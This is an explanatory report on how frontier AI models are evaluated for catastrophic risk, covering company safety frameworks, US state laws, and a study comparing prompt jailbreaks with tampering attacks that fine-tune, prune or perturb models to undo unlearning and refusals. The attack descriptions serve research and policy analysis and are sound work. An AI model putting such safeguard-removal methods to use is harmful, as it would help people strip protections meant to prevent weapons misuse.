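Meta evaluated Muse Spark with its safeguards in place, as customers receive it, and also before adding them, which gave a result closer to the model's underlying capability.

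But the press reported a refusal rate. According to Fortune (2026), Muse Spark refused 98% of the time on one benchmark related to bioweapons. An attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If each of 50 requests had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real refusals are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The refusal rate also applies only to the unmodified model.

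### Stolen weights

A company that keeps its weights private still has to consider an attacker who steals them. Anthropic's policy considers this kind of attacker throughout. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for non-novel weapons, and for novel weapons a defence that holds even against well-resourced groups that obtain and modify the weights. Anthropic thinks the second defence would probably require roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

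The recommendations for automated research go further, covering threats from teams backed by the most capable states and from Anthropic's own employees, up to the chief executive. They also account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. At these levels, the threat model includes people who can change the model as well as those who can only write prompts.

The main defence, however, is to stop the attacker from getting the weights. The policy does not include a test of what a thief could do by fine-tuning them, although such a test would show how much depends on the security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the company's latest framework, welcomes its heightened "Security Level 2+" standard. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind concedes that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts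 them too. Otherwise, an attacker can steal a comparable model that is less secure.

### High capability behind filters, and what changes with open weights

Frameworks often let a company release a very capable model as long as its safeguards keep misuse unlikely. Anthropic calls its protections against biological and chemical weapons ASL-3, after its AI Safety Levels. They include classifiers (separate models that look for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for vetted users, searches for jailbreaks, and controls against theft. OpenAI relies on similar layers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment, which is part of the model itself, and three safeguards outside the model: sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

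Anthropic tests its classifiers through a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and hundreds of people have taken part. In a February 2026 goal, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company acknowledged that it might later face attackers more sophisticated than those it could simulate this way. It set out to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined.

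By 6 October, Anthropic considered the goal complete. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. This meaningfully improves prompt-based testing, because a machine can try far more attacks than a few hundred people. But the testing still measures only how well the classifiers stop someone who has to go through Anthropic's service.

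If a company published the weights of the same model, the capability evaluation result would not change, but the protections that made that result acceptable would stop working. All four layers that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in 2024 (access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and rapid response to jailbreaks) depend on the company running the model itself.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop, a decision that depends on this difference. It reasoned that the biological threat involved large numbers of users getting access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. This reasoning is plausible for a private model, but publishing the weights would let large numbers of people remove the safeguards without a jailbreak or theft.

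Anthropic's policy has no rule for deliberately publishing a model's weights. Its recommendations on misuse cover only harm through a company's products and through stolen weights. To meet the same standard for an open release, a company would have to show that the model was too weak to be dangerous even after modification, or that its built-in safeguards could survive fine-tuning. Google DeepMind would have to revise any safety case that depended on filters in the same way before using it to support publishing the weights.

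Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the model is available in Meta's own apps and, for selected partners, through a private API preview. *Life After Llama* treats this as a turn away from the open-weight releases Meta was known for. Because Meta runs Muse Spark itself, it can reasonably count its added safeguards when it assesses the model's risk, which OpenAI could not do for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

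### The Claude Mythos 5.2 system card

A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it concluded. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how difficult it can be to apply a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the card, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic concludes that the model has not met the threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for investors, announcing that it had met this threshold. It based that finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

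Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is going. Anthropic's definition of the threshold allows for this. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". Dramatic acceleration requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and to find it plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

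Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in total. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

No set of prompts given to one model can measure this, so outside researchers used non-public data from the company in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If the threshold is 2, the central estimate falls on it and the interval extends well to either side.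 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's earlier judgment that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

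Anthropic had acknowledged this kind of difficulty months earlier, in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain result, because the extra work did not depend on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

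The distinction between the company and the model affects which of the policy's requirements apply. Anthropic's policy calls a model "highly capable" if the company concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and its public version omits important information, the policy requires an external review. Given the system card's conclusion, Mythos 5.2 alone does not clearly trigger this requirement. A separate rule on delaying development also covers highly capable models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

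### The dispute over self-set thresholds

Much of the criticism of these frameworks is that a company can change its thresholds as its models approach them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons since the previous report. The July change made the research threshold harder to cross. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

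Anthropic explains the change by saying that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proven difficult to define. If other obstacles slow research as much as AI speeds it up, progress may well continue at its present rate. The company declared the revised threshold met four months later, so the change did not let it avoid that finding. Still, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of why it changed the definition just as it began to matter.

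In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, arguing that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and noted that the old Critical threshold had described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action. The risk has since reappeared in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, including the European Code. According to iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), that document covers manipulation.

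The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news article *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). This applies marginal-risk reasoning to safeguards, so the least careful developer can influence the standards of the others.

Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer link between evaluations and protections. But it objects that the framework commits OpenAI to little, because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had presented the update as a stronger standard for reducing risks sufficiently. Both descriptions can be true, since a written requirement can become stricter and still leave the company to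 decide when it has met it.

Companies can also change who runs the evaluations. iXBT, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams. The evaluations continue, but no single group is now responsible for the most severe scenarios. OpenAI says its recent changes generally tighten standards as its models become more capable, and its conduct over Astra partly supports this.

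The sharpest dispute is over whether a bad result obliges a company to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to reduce interim risk promptly to an acceptable level if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to doing this regardless of what its rivals do. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

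Anthropic replies in the policy that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If it paused and less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as aggressively filtering biological requests and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepted that these were sacrifices, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

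The argument about competition is serious when applied to pausing, but it is a less persuasive reason for vague evaluation rules, since a company can commit to testing its models with tools and without refusals even if its rivals change nothing. Anthropic also argues that exact methods go out of date. This argument is better but incomplete, because Anthropic could update the methods as often as it updates the policy, which it revised four times between April and July 2026.

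External review could make the thresholds that companies set for themselves more credible. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Google DeepMind's new governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic has gone further by giving METR extensive access, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

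## United States laws and guidance on evaluation

Three American states now require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, a previously voluntary practice, and to follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk. California acted first, and New York and Illinois followed with laws that use the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). None of the laws specifies how hard an evaluator must try. Federal guidance covers this more fully, but it is voluntary.

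### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. A start-up with plenty of investment but little revenue could train an equally capable model and publish its weights after posting only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

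The computing total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. For example, if a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The result is a frontier model, although neither stage would pass the threshold alone.

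This rule stops a company from avoiding the law by splitting its training into stages. It probably doesn't apply to someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals with a few hours of fine-tuning. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the downloader has used a tiny fraction of that. The modified copy would therefore need no report of its own, and only the original developer could have anticipated it in an evaluation.

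The framework must cover ten subjects. On evaluation, a company must describe its approach to setting and assessing capability thresholds, applying protections based on the results, reviewing those results before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and using outsiders to assess risks and protections. The law sets no minimum tests and no level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. But a company must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

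A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps the company took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Because the law requires only summaries, a company could report that a model fell below its biology threshold without saying whether the tested version still refused questions. The company can also redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

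The company's framework also determines how much a model must change before the company owes a new report.

### Publicly available information and public weights

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

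The California Legislature excluded risk from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This is a kind of marginal-risk test. It excludes the risk from a model repeating a procedure in a published textbook, but not if the only other source is another foundation model, such as an open-weight model released last year. This prevents each new model from automatically raising the baseline for the next one, a problem Anthropic tries to avoid by comparing its models with the world of 2023.

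The scope of the exclusion is still open to argument. It covers information available in a similar form from other sources, but much of a model's value to an attacker may lie in finding mistakes in the attacker's own laboratory notes. A developer would struggle to show that a textbook contains the same advice. The exclusion could also grow over time, because a model's answer becomes available from another source once somebody posts it on a website.

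SB 53 has no separate rules for open weights. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. A company that publishes weights must provide the same report as one that sells access through an API, and the law does not require it to test what a downloader could do by fine-tuning the model.

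Some of the law's other protections matter less after an open release. The framework must describe how the company secures its "unreleased" weights, but this requirement no longer applies once anyone can download them. Companies must also report unauthorised modification of the weights if it results in death or injury. This presumably excludes modifications that the model's licence allows, although the company would still have to report any catastrophic harm that followed.

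California's legislature found that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, could pose significant catastrophic risk in future, so the law's definitions might need to change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, taking account of views from the open-source community, among others.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

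New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's published code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

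The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, lists the same ten subjects as SB 53. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. A sentence promising rigorous testing might therefore satisfy California's law, but it seems inadequate under New York's wording. A company that described a weak test in detail would satisfy both laws.

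New York also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, and the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could plausibly require companies to publish which tools, computing budget and fine-tuning they used in each evaluation. Its authority to require a particular level of effort is more doubtful, because the law it implements is mainly about disclosure.

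Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The official text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, otherwise follows California's law closely, including on public information and the meaning of "deploy". It also requires companies to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format.

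MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audits do not begin until 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, which leaves roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise. Under the Act, the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028.

### California's laws on auditors

California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme flexible and voluntary, meaning that no developer has to hire one of these organizations.

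The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing verifiers by 1 January 2028. The criteria will cover expertise, independence and conflicts of interest, but each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. A rigorous verifier could propose to fine-tune every open-weight model it assesses, but a developer could instead hire a designated verifier that only sends prompts. Verifiers must report summaries of their methods to the agency and the legislature every year, which should at least make weaker methods visible.

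CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a news organisation's record of the bill's versions, shows the bill becoming less ambitious. An earlier version defined a covered audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. The legal benefit of passing also shrank. Certification would at first have been a defence against a lawsuit over harm, and later would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This seems wise, given that the state has not decided what a good test is.

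The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An auditor may not seek a job with the company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would compromise its independence. The law's official digest describes no rules for testing models.

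| Law | Key date | What developers must disclose about testing | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Approved September 2025 | Their approach, and a summary of results | None required, but they must report how far outsiders were involved |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | Their practice "in detail", and a summary of results | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as SB 53, with machine-readable summaries | Annual audit of compliance |
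| SB 813 (California) | Criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028 | Nothing further | Voluntary |
| AB 1405 (California) | Registry by 1 January 2029 | Nothing further | Registration and independence rules for auditors |

### Federal guidance in NIST AI 800-1

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the federal government's centre for testing AI models, has addressed the quality of tests more directly. It published a first draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

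The drafts advise developers to first identify who might misuse a model and how, and to estimate its dangerous capabilities before training it, for instance by comparing it with existing models. Developers should then measure those capabilities and test whether attackers could get around the safeguards. The assessment should also consider an attacker's ability to fine-tune the model, especially if the developer plans to release the weights. The second draft puts more emphasis on marginal risk.

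None of the three state laws mentions this guidance, but each requires a company to describe how it incorporates "national standards" and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. A company that adopted NIST's advice on fine-tuning in its framework would be legally required to follow it. A company could instead explain that it had considered the advice and preferred its own method.

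### Disclosure or prescribed methods

The best reason to leave testing methods out of a statute is that they change quickly. A law written in 2023 might have required sets of multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about a model that can use software and work for hours on its own. Companies would have had to keep running the old tests while the legislature debated new ones. Anthropic dropped its numerical rules on elicitation after about a year for a similar reason, and a company can amend its policy far more easily than a state can amend a law.

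Disclosure also lets outsiders compare companies and criticise poor tests. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are among the people most likely to know that a test was too easy, and SB 53 also forbids retaliation against them if they report a specific and substantial danger.

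SB 53 standardises only the subjects a company must write about. Two companies can therefore both report that a model is below their biology threshold after using different thresholds, different tools and very different amounts of effort.

The invented model from earlier scored 15% with its refusals in place and 65% after fine-tuning, against a threshold of 60%. If its developer's published framework promised only to test each model as customers receive it, the developer could run that test, report 15% and publish the weights. It would have followed its framework and described its result accurately, yet anyone who can fine-tune the model could take it past the threshold.

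If the developer had run the fine-tuning test and hidden the 65% result, the attorney general could use the ban on misleading statements to argue that its report misled the public about catastrophic risk. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer that never ran the stronger test has a better claim to that exemption than one that hid the result. An attorney general might reply that ignoring such a well-known technique is unreasonable, particularly before an open release, but the law does not settle the point.

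Companies also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. If a company promises to fine-tune every model before releasing it, breaking that promise could cost it $1 million, whereas a promise to use appropriate methods is hard to break. New York requires frameworks to be detailed, which would counter this incentive if the state enforces the requirement.

A law can set a standard for evaluations without prescribing a fixed list of tests. Under the European Code, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of relevant attackers but can choose their own techniques. That standard would have still applied as techniques changed, so the speed of change is a weak argument against it. A better objection is that judging whether a company has met it takes far more skill than checking whether a document is on a website.

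### What an auditor could detect

Illinois requires auditors to be competent, including through experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of what the company published and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

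With that access, an auditor could discover that a company promised to test a version of its model without refusals but tested only the ordinary one, or that it left an unfavourable result out of its summary. Dated records could show that the company raised a threshold after seeing a score, or released a model before anyone had reviewed the assessment. The public could hardly detect these serious failures from a system card.

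The Illinois General Assembly, however, asks the auditor to judge whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company that runs a weak test is still following its framework if the framework permits that test. An expert reading the logs might notice that refusals account for most of the low score, and the auditor could mention this in the report, but the company would still be in compliance.

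The auditor may also be unable to find out what a stronger test would show, because the Act guarantees access to materials but does not mention running new evaluations on the model. A company could argue that its records are enough to judge compliance. In the earlier notation, the auditor can confirm that the company measured *t* or *s* as promised, but would need to attack the model to learn more about *w*.

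The Act also requires the auditor's report to describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Readers should be able to tell whether the auditor tested the model or only read about the tests, unless the company redacts that part.

The audit's timing is also a problem for open weights, because the audit is annual and the Act does not tie it to a release. If an auditor finds in December that a company skipped a promised fine-tuning test on a model it published in January, the company can still run the test but cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

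## An experiment comparing prompt attacks with changes to the model

State laws let developers decide whether to modify a model when they test it. Testing with fine-tuning makes sense for a model whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it too. It is less clear what fine-tuning shows about a model that attackers can only prompt. Che and colleagues studied this by running prompt attacks and attacks that modify the model on the same set of models. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

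The experiment tested how vulnerable language models are to tampering, and whether evaluators can use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. The second idea comes from safety engineering, where engineers design a building to bear several times the load they expect so they don't have to foresee every crowd and storm. Similarly, if a model's safeguards hold against someone who can change its weights, they will probably hold against someone who can only write prompts.

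### The models and the attacks

Che and colleagues started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with 8 billion weights. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. In this case, the knowledge was biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each method used 1,600 passages from biology papers as material to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as material to retain. The researchers saved eight snapshots per method during training and added one model that another group had published, for a total of 65 models.

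The experiment measured each model's remaining knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. A smaller experiment measured how much nine published versions of the same Llama model complied with harmful requests. Eight were trained to refuse such requests, and the ninth was trained to comply with any request.

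Five of the attacks changed the prompt. Two used the model's gradients to search for strings of text that would raise its score, and a third searched for such strings without gradients. In another, a second language model wrote and revised the text. The last was a short introduction that the researchers wrote by hand.

The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations. One pruned it, deleting the 15% of its weights that mattered least. The remaining three fine-tuned it, one on harmless encyclopedia text and two on biology papers. One of the biology attacks updated every weight, and the other used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

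Each attack had to be universal, meaning that one string or one modified model had to work for all the questions. An attack tailored to a single question could push the model towards the right letter, so a correct answer would not be evidence of the model's knowledge.

### One unlearned model in detail

Unlearning is of little use if it also ruins the rest of the model, so Che and colleagues scored each method on both effects:

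***U* = [(*B* − *B′*) − (*G* − *G′*)] / (*B* − *c*)**

- *B* and *B′* = accuracy on the hazardous biology questions before and after unlearning
- *G* and *G′* = general ability before and after
- *c* = the accuracy of random guessing, 0.25

A score of 1 means the model can only guess about hazardous biology but has lost no other ability. The original model scores 0.

The best method was representation rerouting, which trains a model to process hazardous topics in a way unrelated to how it did before. It cut accuracy on the biology questions from 0.70 to 0.26. General ability, measured as a weighted average of three tests, fell from 0.6525 to 0.6425. The model's score fell from 0.64 to 0.61 on a test of broad knowledge (weighted one quarter), rose from 0.41 to 0.44 on a set of exam questions (one quarter), and fell from 0.78 to 0.76 on a test of longer written answers (one half). The method's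 overall score is the drop in biology accuracy minus the drop in general ability, divided by 0.45, which gives (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

Che and colleagues then attacked this model. The best of the five prompt attacks raised its biology accuracy from 0.26 to 0.28, three percentage points above guessing. An evaluator who could only write prompts might reasonably have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised accuracy to 0.66, restoring 0.40 of the 0.44 lost to unlearning.

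This table compares the original model with the best snapshot from four of the eight methods.

| Model | Biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Longer written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
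| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (scrambles activations on hazardous text) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (trains against simulated fine-tuning) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood fine-tuning, and its score of 0.12 for written answers shows that the model had trouble producing fluent text at all.

Che and colleagues report undoing the other methods within 16 training steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Their appendix lists a few runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the claim cannot cover every run. In the shortest run, a single update on 64 short passages from the set of non-hazardous papers raised biology accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

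Tampering also took little compute. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 passes forward and back through the model by the researchers' count, while the most compute-intensive prompt searches needed up to 25,600 forward passes. The comparison is rough because the passes involved texts of different lengths, but an attacker with the weights had no reason to use the prompt searches.

### Recovered knowledge or new knowledge

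A higher score after fine-tuning could mean that the knowledge was still in the model, or that fine-tuning added new knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that tests like these often cannot show which happened.

They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors, then tested it on questions about other fictitious authors. The model was older than the questions, so its original training data could not have included the answers, and facts about one invented person should not help with another. Its accuracy on the second set still rose significantly, presumably because it had learned patterns in how the questions were written.

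Feng and colleagues also found that the results depended on how they determined a model's answer. Fine-tuned models mostly regained their original accuracy when the researchers used the answer letter that the model ranked highest, but some models did not when the researchers used the text of the answer instead.

Prompts have the same problem. One optimised prompt of 100 tokens brought an unlearned model to 53.9% on the hazardous biology questions when the researchers scored answer letters, but to only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. Feng and colleagues calculated that a prompt that long can carry about 1,500 bits, while an answer key for 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions needs about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 × 0.55). The prompt could therefore have supplied answers as well as extracted them. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025)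 similarly attributes many earlier reports of recovered knowledge to output formatting, but finds that some unlearning methods are vulnerable to particular prompts.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the experiment by Che and colleagues. They fine-tuned on biology papers, so their models did not practise answering multiple-choice questions, and one update on 64 harmless passages is unlikely to teach much hazardous biology. Most of the knowledge was therefore probably still in the models. But they measured it only with multiple-choice questions, and some of their attacks trained the models on the same collection of papers that they had used for unlearning. An outside attacker might not know which papers these were, and Feng and colleagues found that relearning takes fewer examples when the examples have the same format as the unlearning data.

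The objection matters much less for open weights than for closed models. Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model does not care whether fine-tuning revives old knowledge or adds new knowledge, as long as the result is useful and cheap. For a closed model, the difference is crucial. A clever prompt might reach knowledge that is still in the model, but if fine-tuning added the knowledge, the test doesn't show what a customer could get from the unmodified model.

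### The direct use, for open or stolen weights

Tampering is a realistic test for models whose weights are open or stolen, and for models with a fine-tuning service. Che and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem obvious, but note that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their open release did not include tampering.

Later work supports this part of their argument on a wider range of models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with nine kinds of tampering. They ran 40 trials with different training settings for each combination of model and attack, because an attack that fails with one setting may work with another. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least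 one attack produced a score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth.

That limit on lost ability is important. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and looked only for the most harmful-sounding answers, full fine-tuning cut one Qwen model's accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%. The model would now answer, but it had lost most of the skill that would make its answers dangerous. Reporting only how often a tampered model complies can therefore overstate the risk.

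The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights. In preliminary runs on larger models, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93 after a short harmful fine-tuning run, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. So size alone gave no protection, at least up to 70 billion weights. The study tested refusals but not unlearned knowledge, so it confirms only half of what Che and colleagues found. It is also not fully independent, since Stephen Casper worked on both studies.

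Governance documents have begun to adopt this conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers analysis under malicious fine-tuning necessary to judge the worst case for an open-weight model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends it before release. The consensus adds that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate the worst case under realistic tampering. This matters because a developer can meet a fine-tuning requirement with a poorly done run, which may underestimate the worst case.

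### The indirect use, for unknown prompt attacks

The more ambitious claim is about models that stay on a company's servers. An evaluator of such a model can try only today's jailbreaks, but customers will find others later. Che and colleagues used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for these future jailbreaks, since the unlearning methods had not trained the models against those five.

Prediction can work only if the different attacks exploit related weaknesses. To check this, the researchers measured how much each of the 11 attacks raised each of the 65 models' scores, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a large table of numbers. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation. This result is encouraging, but it partly reflects the choice of attacks, because the prompt attacks were closely correlated with each other (0.78 to 0.97). The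 strongest pattern also separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks, which suggests that this fine-tuning works at least partly in a different way.

The milder forms of tampering (disturbing activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text) tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers followed this pattern less closely but was usually more effective than the prompt attacks. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

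A harder test used an attack that UK AISI had developed privately. The team members from UK AISI knew how it worked, but the others had no access to it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were also weaker, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted the results to some extent.

Che and colleagues also asked whether adding tampering attacks helps an evaluator who already has several prompt attacks. They used the results of a few attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt attack, and checked the predictions on unlearning methods they had left out. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from *r* = 0.77 to 0.83. For the same comparison, the appendix reports a gain of 0.05 to 0.1 in R², the share of variation explained.

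Some of that gain is automatic. The best group drawn from all the attacks cannot be worse than the best group of prompt attacks, because the prompt-only groups are among the options. With five prompt attacks to choose from (a sixth was held out) and six kinds of tampering, there are 330 possible groups of four, of which only 5 contain just prompt attacks. The best of 330 will tend to look better than the best of 5 even if tampering adds little information.

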